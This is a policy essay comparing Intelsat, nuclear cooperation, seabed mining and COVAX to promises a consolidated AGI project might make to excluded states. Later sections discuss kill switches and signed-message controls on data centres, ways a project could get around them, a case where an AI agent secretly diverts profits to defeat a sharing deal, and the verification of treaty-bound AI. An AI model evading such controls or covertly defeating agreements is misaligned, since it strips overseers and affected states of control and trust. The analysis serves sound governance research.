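Critics of Atoms for Peace have long suspected that it spread the ability to build weapons along with the reactors. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, tested this with data on more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that recipients of peaceful help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed, especially if they also faced a security threat. Even training scientists and supplying research reactors raised the risk. He argues that such help makes a bomb cheaper and more achievable, which tempts leaders who feel threatened.

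In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, Brown and Kaplow (2014) studied the IAEA's technical cooperation since 1972. They found that countries that received help related to the nuclear fuel cycle, which includes enrichment and the handling of used fuel, were significantly more likely to pursue weapons. This is awkward for the treaty because the agency that inspects countries for cheating also gave some of them useful knowledge.

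Other researchers disagree about how much civilian help matters. Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) attributes the danger to sensitive assistance, such as help building enrichment plants, and not to ordinary civilian cooperation. Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) argues that a civilian programme makes a country more capable of building a bomb, but also makes a secret weapons effort easier to detect and sanctions more costly. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, since a government that already wants a bomb has a strong reason to ask for fuel-cycle help and call it peaceful.

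The disagreement is mostly about ordinary reactors and nuclear training, and both sides regard help with enrichment and reprocessing as dangerous. This fits the race models, in which sharing capability can draw a lagging state into a race, while sharing the proceeds would not. For an AI project, model weights and training chips are probably closer to an enrichment plant, and a finished medical application to a radiotherapy machine.

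The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted. Only India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan have never joined, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. Members gain from their neighbours' restraint, many rely on American protection, and leaving would invite sanctions. These reasons have probably mattered more than the promised benefits. Excluded states would have a similar interest in one another's restraint over AI, but they would be holding back in favour of a project that was still building the dangerous technology.

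### Intelsat and the single satellite system

The Intelsat case involves less danger and more money, and MacAskill chose it as the model for "Intelsat for AGI". The United States could have built a global satellite network alone. It had the rockets, and the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), which Congress created for the purpose in 1962, raised $200 million from investors and ordered its first satellite before any international agreement existed. According to Forethought, the United States chose partners anyway because it wanted a quick success in the space race, wanted to win over developing countries before the Soviet Union did, and feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a monopoly serving only rich countries.

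European governments considered threatening to build a rival network but concluded that they didn't have the technology. By committing to a "single global" system, they therefore mostly gave up the option of building one later. They still had some leverage, because the satellites needed ground stations in other countries and each country had one vote in the international body that allocated radio frequencies.

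#### The opening American vote

Governments opened the interim agreement for signature in August 1964. Each country's votes depended on its quota, the percentage of the costs it would pay. Negotiators had based the quotas on estimates of international telephone traffic. Forethought reports that the United States began with 60.1% of the votes and that its share could never fall below 50.5%. These figures are inconsistent, because new members could take up to 17% in total, which would shrink every founder's quota in proportion. The United States' share would then fall from 60.1% to 49.9% (60.1 × 0.83), less than a majority.

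The error is in the first figure. The American quota is 61.0% in the treaty text, published in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). That gives a floor of 61.0 × 0.83, or 50.6%. A journal note, *Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1965), has the same number, and the 19 opening quotas add up to exactly 100% only if the American one is 61.0%. Britain had the second-largest quota, 8.4%, and the Vatican had the smallest, 0.05%.

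The difference of less than one percentage point decided whether the United States had a permanent veto. With more than half the votes, it could pass ordinary business alone and block anything. On 14 listed matters, including budgets, large contracts and the type of satellite, it also needed 12.5 percentage points of the vote from other members. For some of these matters, the requirement fell to 8.5 points after 60 days without a decision. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so at the start the United States could pass measures on those matters against a united Europe if it waited 60 days and persuaded all three.

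Intelsat's members shared the expected cost of $200 million in proportion to their quotas, so the United States' share was $122 million and the Vatican's was $100,000. They received a return on this investment, satellite service, and free use of inventions that came out of Intelsat's contracts. But they could use the inventions only for Intelsat's own equipment, not to build a rival system.

#### A renegotiation that favoured the outsiders

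In return for these favourable terms, the Americans promised to renegotiate. The interim agreement required a committee report on permanent arrangements by January 1969 and a conference within three months of the report, with new terms to follow by 1970. Talks took longer than planned, and the permanent agreement came into force on 12 February 1973. This agreement, whose text is in the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), cut American power considerably.

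| | Interim terms, 1964 | Permanent terms, 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| American share of votes | 61.0% at first, at least 50.6% later | No more than 40%, however much it used the system |
| Who managed the satellites | COMSAT, an American company | Intelsat's own staff, after a transition that ended in 1979 |
| Votes for an important decision | The American votes plus 12.5 points | Four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all governors but three |
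| Seats for small members | A country or group with at least 1.5% | Also regional groups of five or more members, whatever they had invested |
| Separate international systems | Not allowed | Allowed after consultation |

The rule in the third row ended the American veto. With 40% of the votes, the United States could prevent a two-thirds majority, but a proposal still passed if all but three governors supported it, so the United States needed at least three other governors on its side to block anything. Forethought's draft, which gives the United States 52%, is much closer to the 1964 terms than to those of 1973.

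The promise held because the outsiders' bargaining position improved over time. Forethought explains that all parties expected the American technical lead to shrink, so the United States tried to make the interim terms last as long as possible. It had made its most important choice, the type of satellite, while it was in control, so conceding the rest mattered less. An AI project that expected its lead to grow would have the opposite incentive.

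#### Access for poorer countries

Intelsat had to offer service to all areas of the world "on a non-discriminatory basis" and charge every user the same rate for the same type of use, so a telephone company in a small African country paid the same rate as AT&T. The treaty also let organisations in non-member countries buy capacity at the same rates. According to Katkin's *Communication Breakdown?* (2005), Intelsat had 144 members by 2000 but served 214 countries and territories. Some of those territories belonged to members, but the system clearly reached well beyond its membership.

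Of the four cases, Intelsat is the best example of outsiders getting regular access for decades. It worked partly because countries could easily check the rule by comparing their bills with the published rates. Poorer countries gave up very little in return, so Intelsat is better evidence of whether a supplier will keep serving them than of whether benefits can persuade a capable rival to hold back.

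Partners able to develop the technology themselves did not accept restraint indefinitely. In the early 1970s France and Germany wanted the United States to launch their Symphonie communications satellites. Washington agreed only if they used the satellites for experiments and did not compete commercially with Intelsat. American rockets launched the satellites, the first in 1974. The restriction protected Intelsat's monopoly for a few years, but the dispute strengthened the European case for an independent launcher. Europe's Ariane rocket first flew in 1979 and became a lasting competitor to American launchers.

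#### How the arrangement ended

In November 1984 President Reagan decided that the national interest required satellite systems that would compete with Intelsat. Intelsat's 109 members passed a resolution against this, and only the United States opposed it. The Intelsat treaty gave members a procedure for objecting to a rival system that would cause Intelsat "significant economic harm", but they didn't use it, and Katkin doubts that they could have enforced an objection. The first private American competitor launched a satellite in 1988.

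Undersea fibre-optic cables did Intelsat at least as much damage. By 1996 they carried three times as much ordinary telephone traffic as satellites on the routes that COMSAT served. By 1999 Intelsat owned only 17 of the more than 200 commercial satellites in high orbit. Competition forced it to cut prices on busy routes, and the equal-price rule meant it had to cut them in developing countries too. The Cold War motive for serving those countries had also gone, as Forethought points out. In 2000 Congress passed a law that required Intelsat to privatise. Its members approved the details unanimously, and a private company took over the satellites on 18 July 2001. Investors bought that company in 2005 for $5 billion, including $2 billion of debt.

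Privatisation alarmed countries that depended on Intelsat for all their international connections. The members therefore kept a small treaty body, with no satellites of its own, to supervise contracts that required the new company to serve these "lifeline" countries at rates no higher than before. Katkin expected the contracts to survive even if the company went bankrupt. Some feared that Washington might use its new legal authority over the company to disconnect a hostile country. Katkin thought this unlikely because American law and trade commitments stood in the way, but he acknowledged that Congress could change the law. His confidence might be harder to apply to AI after the June 2026 order that switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

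### Shared revenue from the deep seabed

The law of the sea is the closest precedent for agreeing to share a technology's profits before anyone has earned them. Parts of the ocean floor are covered with nodules, potato-sized lumps rich in nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. In the 1960s companies in a few rich countries seemed close to mining them. Developing countries feared that these companies would take everything, and in 1970 the United Nations General Assembly declared the seabed outside national waters "the common heritage of mankind".

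The 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea turned this into rules. Every member gave up the right to claim or mine that seabed on its own authority. Developing countries also made concessions elsewhere in the treaty, including a right for foreign warships to pass through straits that lay in coastal states' waters. They received in return an International Seabed Authority that would license all mining and share the income, and the promised terms were unusually specific:

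- A mining company could choose to pay the Authority 5% of the market value of its metals for the first ten years and 12% after that, or a smaller royalty plus a share of its net profit.
- It had to propose an area large enough for two mines, and the Authority would keep half for developing countries or for its own mining company, the Enterprise.
- It had to sell its mining technology to the Enterprise on fair terms if the Enterprise couldn't buy it elsewhere.
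- Rich members would help to pay for the Enterprise's first mine.

Ronald Reagan refused to sign, mainly because of these provisions, and most other industrial countries stayed out too. By late 1993 sixty countries had ratified the convention, enough to bring it into force a year later. Nearly all were developing countries, so the Authority would have had no money and no mining companies.

#### The 1994 agreement

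Negotiators solved this by changing the seabed rules before they took effect. The 1994 implementing agreement replaced the royalty percentages with the principle that payments be fair and similar to those for mining on land. It removed the duties to sell technology and to finance the Enterprise, which would now have to work through joint ventures. It also guaranteed the United States, as the largest economy, a seat on the Authority's council if it joined.

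Most industrial countries then ratified. The United States signed the 1994 agreement, but the Senate has never approved the convention, so developing countries gave up much of the promised benefit partly to attract a country that has not joined. They had little choice, because their restraint was worth almost nothing to companies that could already mine, and legal certainty was all they could offer. The poorer excluded states would be in a similar position if a consolidated AI project asked to renegotiate.

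More than thirty years later, the Authority still has no mining revenue to share. Nobody has begun commercial mining. Metal prices, technical difficulties and environmental objections have delayed it, and governments haven't finished the mining rules. The Authority has issued about 30 exploration contracts, but the contractors' fees go towards its running costs. Developing countries have received some training places and a right to sponsor mining in the reserved areas. Even there, foreign companies do much of the work. The Metals Company, based in Canada, explored reserved areas in the Pacific through subsidiaries that Nauru and Tonga sponsored.

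#### American licences outside the Authority

On 24 April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up licences for seabed mining in international waters under a 1980 American law. Five days later The Metals Company's American subsidiary applied for a permit to mine in the Pacific. Leticia Carvalho, secretary-general of the International Seabed Authority, objected that no state could lawfully allow mining there outside the Authority. In January 2026 the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration changed its rules to let companies apply for an exploration licence and a mining permit together, which shortens the process.

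The United States hasn't ratified the treaty, so it isn't strictly reneging. But the common system loses much of its value if a company can get a licence from Washington and pay the Authority nothing. Trump's order asked officials to report on whether an international benefit-sharing mechanism was feasible. Such a mechanism would be a voluntary substitute for the guarantee. The 1980 law set up a small tax on seabed mining to build a fund for sharing revenue under a future treaty, but the tax expired ten years later without anyone having mined anything.

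The expected revenue from seabed mining kept failing to arrive, and excluded states could wait in the same way if an AI project kept reinvesting its profit. The comparison is limited because the argument for sharing seabed revenue was that nobody owned the seabed, whereas an AI project's members would have paid for what they were sharing.

### Vaccines, and the pathogens used to make them

Pandemic vaccines are the most recent case and the only one in which the promised good was suddenly scarce. In 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO), the vaccine alliance Gavi and the epidemic research fund CEPI set up COVAX to buy vaccines for the world, aiming to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021. Donors would pay for doses for 92 poorer economies, and richer countries could buy their own through the scheme.

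Poorer countries gave up less under COVAX than in the other cases. They didn't promise restraint, and few could have outbid rich governments for vaccines. Some relied on COVAX and lost time they could have spent negotiating their own contracts. The African Union arranged a separate purchase of up to 400 million doses from Johnson & Johnson in March 2021 so that it wouldn't depend on COVAX alone.

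#### Deliveries in 2021

COVAX depended heavily on the Serum Institute of India, which made the AstraZeneca vaccine under licence. By late March 2021 the institute had supplied COVAX with 28 million doses, and COVAX expected about 90 million more by the end of April. Infections in India then rose steeply, and the government held back exports to vaccinate its own people, so the institute couldn't ship the vaccines despite its contract. Exports to COVAX resumed only in November.

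Like India, the European Union restricted vaccine exports. It required manufacturers to get permission before exporting, and in March 2021 Italy used this rule to stop 250,000 doses going to Australia. The United States used its wartime production powers to give American orders priority for supplies. Rich countries had also signed contracts directly with manufacturers before COVAX had raised enough money to compete. Canada reserved several doses for every inhabitant and also took some from COVAX.

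In September 2021 COVAX cut its forecast for the year from two billion doses to about 1.4 billion. It delivered its billionth dose on 15 January 2022, so it had reached less than half of its original target by the end of 2021. UNICEF, which handled the deliveries, said that poorer countries had rejected more than 100 million donated doses in December 2021 alone, mostly because they were close to expiry. By the time COVAX closed at the end of 2023, two years after its original deadline, it had delivered nearly two billion doses to 146 economies. Most people had by then caught the virus or got a vaccine elsewhere. Gavi estimated that COVAX's doses had prevented about 2.7 million deaths in the poorer countries.

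#### An exchange that governments still haven't finished

Vaccine makers need samples or genetic sequences of new viruses, which often appear in poorer countries. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of H5N1 bird flu because companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford. This led to a WHO agreement in 2011 under which companies that receive pandemic flu samples promise some of their vaccines or other products in return.

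The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which governments adopted in May 2025, extends the idea to other dangerous pathogens. During a pandemic, participating manufacturers would aim to give WHO access to 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests, at least half of it for free. But the agreement left the details to an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing, and Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* reports that governments can't sign or ratify the agreement until they finish the annex.

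Negotiators missed their first deadline in May 2026, and two more weeks of talks in July ended without consensus. According to the Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*, the main difficulty was that developed countries wanted companies to have anonymous access to genetic sequences, while developing countries wanted users to sign enforceable contracts. Under anonymous access, countries can't ask a company for vaccines because they don't know it used the sequence. This problem is hard to avoid because once a laboratory publishes a sequence, the country that sent the sample has nothing left to withhold.

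At the next meeting in September, governments were still discussing what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential, which laboratories and databases would take part, and to whom an advisory group would report. Ramakrishnan (2026), who writes for Third World Network, a group that campaigns for developing countries' interests, reports in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* that they reached no consensus but that delegations from both sides described the mood as calm. After a ninth meeting in November, governments said again that they aimed to finish in time for the May 2027 World Health Assembly, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

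After COVAX, poorer countries have refused to accept a vague promise, and their refusal has delayed a treaty that all sides say they want. States excluded from an AI project might be equally unwilling to accept an offer of only "a fair share."

### What kept the promises alive, and what ended them

Some features of AI resemble each of these cases, but none of them matches it closely.

| Case | How bargaining power shifted | What resembles AI | What doesn't |
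|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear energy | Exporters coordinated after 1974 and kept back the most sensitive technology | The same technology has peaceful and military uses | Several rival exporters, and weapons states that mostly left the others' civilian economies alone |
| Intelsat | The American lead shrank, and later Washington's motive for serving others faded | A commercial technology, an American lead and votes in proportion to investment | Satellites gave nobody decisive power, and rivals eventually caught up |
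| Deep seabed | Industrial countries stayed out until the others accepted weaker terms | Outsiders were to share a fortune that didn't yet exist | Nobody owned the resource, and the fortune still hasn't arrived |
| Pandemic vaccines | Scarcity made each producing country keep its doses | A sudden need, and production in a few countries | Rivals developed several vaccines within a year or two |

The promises lasted best when the supplier gained something from keeping them. Intelsat earned money from every customer, and during the Cold War the United States also earned goodwill. IAEA cooperation continues partly because the countries that pay for it want the inspections that go with it. By contrast, in April 2021 India's government had nothing to gain from exporting vaccines that its own citizens were demanding. A project with AGI might need its customers less than Intelsat did.

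Precise terms helped only once the arrangement was running. The equal-price rule protected poorer satellite users until privatisation, and the rule that replaced it capped their rates. Negotiators cancelled the equally precise seabed royalties before anyone had paid them, because the countries that would have had to pay had not yet joined. Nuclear exporters had the most room to narrow their promise of "the fullest possible exchange", which was the vaguest of these promises.

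In each case a single government could badly damage the arrangement by changing its own policy. The United States allowed competitors to Intelsat, withdrew from the Iran deal and began licensing seabed miners. India stopped vaccine exports. The recipients objected each time, but none of these governments faced a penalty large enough to change its mind. Four cases are too few to estimate how often such promises fail, and researchers tend to discuss these four because they already resemble benefit-sharing. They do suggest that such promises are hardest to keep when the supplier needs the good itself, and that a legal obligation to outsiders offers little protection then.

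Nobody knows whether AI would ever be scarce in this sense. Unlike a vaccine, a model costs almost nothing to copy. But running one takes chips and electricity, and the leaders of a project with a valuable model might want every available chip for their own research. They would then have to choose between serving poorer countries and training the next model, a choice like the one the Indian government faced in March 2021.

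## Ways to make the promise harder to break

A consolidated project is most likely to keep its promise if breaking it would leave the project worse off. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* models bargaining between humans and more capable AI systems. In this model, the weaker side's leverage comes from how much the stronger side needs it and how much damage it could do if bargaining fails. Without much of either, the weaker side gets only what it would have had with no deal, which may be less than it had before the stronger side appeared.

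An excluded state can improve its position by collecting things the project can't take back, or by keeping some power to hurt the project. Researchers have also suggested building the treaty into the project's own AI systems, a safeguard that wouldn't depend on the excluded states' strength. No government has used any of these methods to secure a share in AI, so the case for each rests on argument and analogy.

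### Payment in advance and money held abroad

The simplest way is to pay early, because the project can't easily take back what it has already paid. Paying early can also reduce the total share that the project has to offer. A rival that would accept a guaranteed 14% of the prize would want a promise of about 21% if it saw a 65% chance of payment. If the project paid 5% at once, the rival would want a promise of only about 14% more, for a total of about 19%.

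Paying excluded states early would make the promise harder to break, but the project would have the least money when early payment would do the most good. A recipient could also spend the money on chips and resume racing, so Stafford and Trager's model counts against paying everything in advance.

Escrow deals with the recipient's temptation to take the money and break its word, because a third party holds the money until the recipient has done its part. The United States and Iran, which hardly trusted each other, used escrow to end the hostage crisis in January 1981. The United States moved nearly $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets to the Bank of England, which released the money after Algeria certified that the 52 American hostages had left Iran. Iran also put $1 billion into an account in the Netherlands to pay American claims, and a tribunal in The Hague later awarded Americans more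 than $2 billion.

A project that wanted to renege on money in escrow would have to pressure whoever holds it. In September 2023 South Korea transferred $6 billion of Iranian oil revenue to Qatar for humanitarian purchases. After Hamas attacked Israel the next month, American officials said Qatar had agreed not to release the money for the time being. An escrow for excluded states would be safer if several countries held parts of it and if some of it were in assets other than dollars, because dollar payments mostly pass through American banks.

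A deposit held in escrow would have to be large. At a profit of $1 trillion a year, Forethought's draft treaty would pay countries in good standing $100 billion, so a deposit of one year's payments would equal a tenth of the cost of the training run that MacAskill expects by the end of the decade. A project with overwhelming capability could probably intimidate or hack the trustee, and it might by then earn so much that losing the deposit would not matter. Money that recipients had already spent on power stations and hospitals would be much harder to take back.

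### Shares and votes granted early

Under Forethought's draft, members could cancel a country's shares by voting to end its good standing. Shares would protect the country better if they became its permanent property in instalments. A country entitled to 1% of the project could receive a tenth of that for each year it met the conditions. After six years, the project could refuse only the remaining 0.4%. The country should also be free to sell its shares, so that it could take cash instead of relying on a promise that might be broken. Buyers would have the same doubts about the promise, though, so they would pay less for the shares.

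A project that wanted to renege could issue new shares to dilute the old ones, or keep its profits out of the accounts. Ordinary votes wouldn't prevent this unless outsiders held a large block. Bostrom mentions the "golden share", a single share whose holder can veto a specified kind of decision. He has host governments in mind and considers it a mild form of nationalisation. Excluded states could jointly hold one that covered only the issue of new shares and changes to the payment formula.

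Bostrom trusts property law more than treaties, and one of the two American cases he cites is atomic cooperation with Britain. Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to cooperate on atomic energy in 1943, and a year later they agreed to continue after the war unless both sides decided to stop. Congress cut Britain off with the McMahon Act of 1946, although British scientists had worked on the bomb. Britain then built its own bomb, and regained full cooperation only in 1958, a year after it tested a hydrogen bomb. Its own capability evidently persuaded Washington more than the written promise had.

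The other case involved the Black Hills of South Dakota, which an 1868 treaty guaranteed to the Sioux. The US Army seized the land after prospectors found gold there. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled the seizure illegal and awarded the Sioux about $100 million, which they have refused because they want the land. Their property rights did lead to compensation, but it took a century. A state that had shown restraint in exchange for influence or security might be just as dissatisfied with money.

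Excluded states can still enforce their shares against a very powerful project if its leaders keep obeying courts. Otherwise, the leaders can ignore the shares, which are recorded in a register they control.

### Data centres abroad and keys to stop them

Bostrom points out that if the project put some of its data centres in other countries, a host could seize them as a last resort. A newsletter post from Forethought advises middle powers, meaning advanced economies other than the United States and China, to host secure data centres in exchange for guaranteed access. AI companies might welcome this, because it would strengthen their position in disputes with their own government.

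The host would get the chips but probably not the model, because the project could encrypt the weights and destroy the key. The chips would still be useful if the host already had the weights of an older model to run on them.

Other countries could also hold the means to switch the machines off. In Forethought's summary of its plan, the leaders of all nine founding members have access to "kill switches", and the encrypted weights are split so that nobody can use them unless two-thirds of the founders agree. The draft treaty omits both safeguards. These safeguards are meant to stop the United States from taking over the project, so excluded states would benefit only if a founder used them on those states' behalf.

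Bostrom describes a version that could include more countries. Each key-holder regularly sends a signed message, and the data centres run only while enough messages arrive. If any eight of twelve key-holders could stop the machines, the data centres would need messages from at least five to keep running. A project that wanted to renege would first have to replace the hardware that checks the messages, or move its work to a site without it.

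Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* criticises the AI Futures Project's Plan A, in which American data centres sit in Mongolia and need messages from China, while Chinese ones sit in Canada and need messages from the United States. Its author worries that inspectors might take days to notice a breach, and that destroying the data centres might take days more. In that time the cheating state could copy its weights elsewhere or send troops to defend the site. Plan A also lets computing capacity grow while it holds back software. If the deal collapsed in 2033, AI research by AI systems could therefore run about 25 times faster than without the deal, so a process that would have taken a year would take two weeks.

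The author worries most that the wronged side wouldn't use its power. If the United States cheated and China responded by destroying American data centres, China would lose its own as well. Both countries would fall back on older chips in storage, leaving China with a tenth of America's computing power, down from more than half. Friedman also doubts that deliberately making data centres vulnerable would bring stability, and objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations instead of governments with their own interests.

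A country's threat to stop the data centres is even less believable when the dispute is about benefits. If the project cut the country's benefits by a quarter, the country would lose the other three-quarters by stopping the data centres, including any service its hospitals relied on. A milder power would be easier to use. Each key-holder could be allowed to pause a few percent of the machines without damaging them, so that if a payment was late, the project would lose a little computing power until it paid.

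A working switch would still matter to a project with overwhelming capability, because the project's AI systems run on the machines the switch controls. But the project would have strong reason to find a way around the switch before anyone used it.

### Chips and equipment supplied on condition

Some states already have something they could withhold if the promise were broken. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) discusses states that try to become indispensable in one area, and calls ASML's monopoly on extreme ultraviolet machines a bargaining chip for the Netherlands. Leicht, in *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers*, recommends that middle powers find a sector that AI progress must pass through to have real-world effects, and build their economic and foreign policy around it. The Bennett School (2026) at Cambridge lists energy, raw materials, data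 and skilled people among the inputs to AI, so some states without a chip industry may also have something to withhold.

Forethought's newsletter post proposes an explicit trade in which middle powers keep supplying chips as long as the United States gives them access to frontier AI. They would seek the same commercial terms as American companies and comparable access for their armed forces. If the United States refused, they would turn to China, which the author considers the only credible alternative. The author admits that politicians would find this idea extreme today.

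A project could prepare to break this deal by stockpiling chips or building its own factories. Stockpiles would protect it for a while, because suppliers can only stop new deliveries. If the project's computing power would otherwise double every year, a complete halt in deliveries would leave it with half as much as planned after one year and a quarter after two. Suppliers could also disrupt existing factories by withholding the regular servicing and spare parts that ASML's machines need.

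This makes supply one of the best devices while the project is still growing through new hardware, but it does little against a project that pulls far ahead in a few months through better software. It is also risky to use. ASML makes the light sources for its most advanced machines in San Diego, so the United States could retaliate against the Netherlands. A supplier would also normally bargain for its own access. Kenya would benefit only if the suppliers made its share one of their conditions, and they would have little reason to take that risk for Kenya.

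### Older models released after a fixed delay

A project can't recall weights it has published, but Forethought's draft treats each release as a major decision, so the United States could block any release on its own. A treaty could instead require the project to publish each model's weights after a fixed period, such as two years, unless an independent panel found that publishing them would be dangerous.

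To make future releases harder to cancel, the project could deposit an encrypted copy of every new model abroad, and trustees in several countries could each hold part of the key until the release date. To renege, the project would have to stop making deposits, which outsiders would notice. The two-year wait before release should start when training ends. Otherwise the project could keep its best models for internal use, and the wait would never begin.

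The main weakness is that old models fall behind quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimated in 2025 that larger training runs, better algorithms and improvements made after training together had the same effect as multiplying training computation by more than 30 each year. On that trend, a two-year-old model would be behind by a factor of about 900 in effective training computation. The paper also predicts that AI will speed up technological progress roughly tenfold. If AI progressed that much faster too, two years would bring as much AI progress as twenty do now. Negotiators could count generations of models instead of years, although they would then have to define a generation.

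Published weights would also reach countries that had broken the agreement, so publishing them wouldn't reward restraint. A project that wanted to keep everything to itself could try to persuade the panel that every model was dangerous.

Even if the project were overwhelmingly powerful, recipients would keep the models they already had. An old model can still teach mathematics or help a nurse diagnose an illness, but it won't protect a country from a much newer one.

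### Small steps and renegotiation dates

If the two sides exchange many small concessions, neither can lose much at once. An excluded state might close one training facility and receive a year of payments, then admit inspectors and receive computing hardware, rather than give up its whole programme in return for a single promise.

The project can break this arrangement simply by skipping the next step. It will take each step only while the state's restraint is worth more to it than the benefits cost. Suppose restraint is worth 10 to the project in the first year and a fifth less each year after that, as the project's lead grows, and that the benefits cost 4 a year. Restraint would be worth about 4.1 in the fifth year and 3.3 in the sixth, when the project would stop providing the benefits.

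If both sides knew that the project would stop needing the state after the fifth year, the exchange might collapse much sooner. The state would have no reason to hold back in the fifth year, because no later payment would depend on it. The project would expect this and have no reason to pay that year, and the same reasoning would then apply to the fourth. Uncertainty about when the project will stop needing the state makes cooperation easier to sustain. Exchanging in small steps helps while neither side knows who is ahead, but does almost nothing once one side clearly is.

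A treaty can also set dates for renegotiating its terms, as Intelsat's did. Forethought's draft ties its date to the development of AGI, which is probably too late for states outside the project. If there were any doubt that AGI had arrived, an expert committee would decide, but the draft doesn't specify who would appoint the committee.

Holding conferences earlier and more often would help. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reports that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5 times a year. If a conference met each time that computation grew tenfold, it would meet roughly every eighteen months on that trend, and more often if progress accelerated.

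What happens when negotiators fail to agree matters even more. If the old terms expire, the project can end its obligations by stalling, whereas if they continue, stalling costs it money. But a renegotiation date only lets outsiders use whatever leverage they still have, so it doesn't help them if the project no longer needs anything from them.

### A bloc of excluded or middle powers

Countries can make most of these threats more effectively together. Les Rencontres Économiques' *Power in the Twenty-First Century* argues that Washington has more leverage when it deals with countries one at a time. It also warns that a coalition moves only as fast as its least ambitious member if every member has a veto, so a bloc would need rules that let a majority act without the rest.

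A bloc could protect the Netherlands from the consequences of using its control of ASML, though it wouldn't make that control more complete. A commentary on interest.co.nz discusses agreements under which countries would respond together to tariff pressure on any one of them, like NATO's promise of mutual defence. A similar agreement could cover AI, so that a project that cut off one member would lose the cooperation of all.

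The project's obvious response to a bloc of excluded states would be to buy off members one by one. The bloc could make that expensive by requiring that any benefit offered to one member go to all. Offering one country an extra $1 billion a year would then cost the project $30 billion a year in a bloc of thirty. The rule would also help poorer members, which have little leverage of their own.

The same commentary is sceptical about AI, arguing that the dominance of American and Chinese companies leaves middle powers with little leverage. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) is more optimistic. It accepts that middle powers can't match the US or China in every part of AI, but argues that they need only enough capacity, choice and bargaining power to keep dependence from becoming subordination. That includes being able to move their data and services to another supplier. It identifies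 industrial uses of AI as their best opportunity.

A consolidated project would remove much of that choice, so the bloc should form before the project does. Forethought's plan also has a coalition forming early, but its members would become founders of the project. The states left out would have to form a second bloc with weaker members. Against an overwhelming project, any bloc's leverage would be limited to what its members could still withhold.

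### AI systems trained to keep the treaty

Governments may soon carry out much of their work through AI agents, systems that act on instructions with little supervision. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes training these agents to obey their government except when an instruction would breach a particular treaty. Such agents might make a leading state's promises to share benefits nearly irrevocable.

Without such training, AI agents could make promises less credible than they are now. An official might refuse an illegal order, tell a journalist about it or worry about prosecution, while an agent loyal only to its government would do none of these things. *Treaty-Following AI* cites experiments in which people cheated more when they delegated tasks to machines, and machines obeyed requests to cheat far more often than human agents did.

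An earlier essay, *Law-Following AI 3*, describes how an agent could defeat a profit-sharing deal. Two companies agree to split their profits from AGI. One company's AI then earns money secretly and sends cheques straight to that company's shareholders. The money never passes through the company, so the other one can't claim it. The essay's remedy is a contract with several unusual terms:

- Every sufficiently advanced AI system that either side trains, uses or benefits from must follow the law and treat the agreement as binding on it.
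- A neutral third party, bound to secrecy so that it can't be used for spying, may inspect those systems and how they were trained.
- If a term is ambiguous, the AI systems must follow the reading that restricts them more.
- Neither side may use AI against the other in a dispute unless the other has free and equal access to the same AI.

An excluded state would especially need the last term, because otherwise it might have to argue its case against the project's much better AI lawyers.

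#### Refusing to pay and failing to pay

Treaty-bound agents would be better at preventing harmful acts than at making sure payments arrive. An agent would refuse an order to slow down a compliant country's access, but leaders could withhold money by never telling any agent to send it. *Treaty-Following AI* allows for treaties that compel actions as well as forbid them, so a treaty could instruct the agents that run the accounts and the API to keep serving every country in good standing. To cut a country off, leaders would then have to retrain or replace those agents, or do the work by hand.

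The treaty would need to be much more precise than Forethought's draft. A machine told to provide "a fair share of newly-valuable resources" would have to decide for itself what was fair. As solutions, *Treaty-Following AI* considers having agents apply the general international rules for interpreting treaties, or setting up a special court for each agreement.

#### Who checks the AI

An excluded state would need to know that the project had trained its agents to keep the treaty, was using only those agents, and couldn't easily change them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists advances in algorithms and in distributed training, which spreads one training run over many sites, as possible obstacles to verification. It also warns that there may be no time to develop verification methods if governments start only after a disaster.

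The Forethought post on middle powers suggests training superintelligence to refuse to help either the United States or China crush other countries, and perhaps also to guarantee those countries equal access to frontier AI. The post acknowledges that the limit would be binding only if the American government could not retrain the AI, switch it off or build a stronger one. The government would in effect have handed over military and political power permanently, which the American public might consider insane. The author compares checking such an arrangement to predicting who would win a civil war, because inspectors would have to establish that no combination of people and other AI systems could overpower the treaty-bound one.

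Most excluded states would also lack the experts to inspect the project. They might rely on an AI inspector, which could examine the project's systems, report only whether they complied, and then forget what it had seen. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests using AI delegates that forget in a similar way for negotiations between rivals. But the project itself would probably build the most capable inspector.

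Negotiators could start by applying the treaty's terms only to the AI agents that handle payments and access. Excluded states could check some of that work by comparing what they received with what the treaty promised. Binding the AI itself is the only safeguard that might get stronger as the project does, since a more capable AI would also be better at upholding the treaty. It is also the least proven, and excluded states that misjudged it would have nothing to fall back on.

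### Whether any of this survives a decisive advantage

Sceptics think a project that had far outgrown everyone else could get around all of these devices. The argument in *The Manhattan Trap* against relying on commitments between states would apply to most of them. Bostrom himself concedes that extraordinary enough political forces could overcome any legal framework. The Forethought post warns that middle powers will have less leverage the longer they wait to ask for binding limits on superintelligence.

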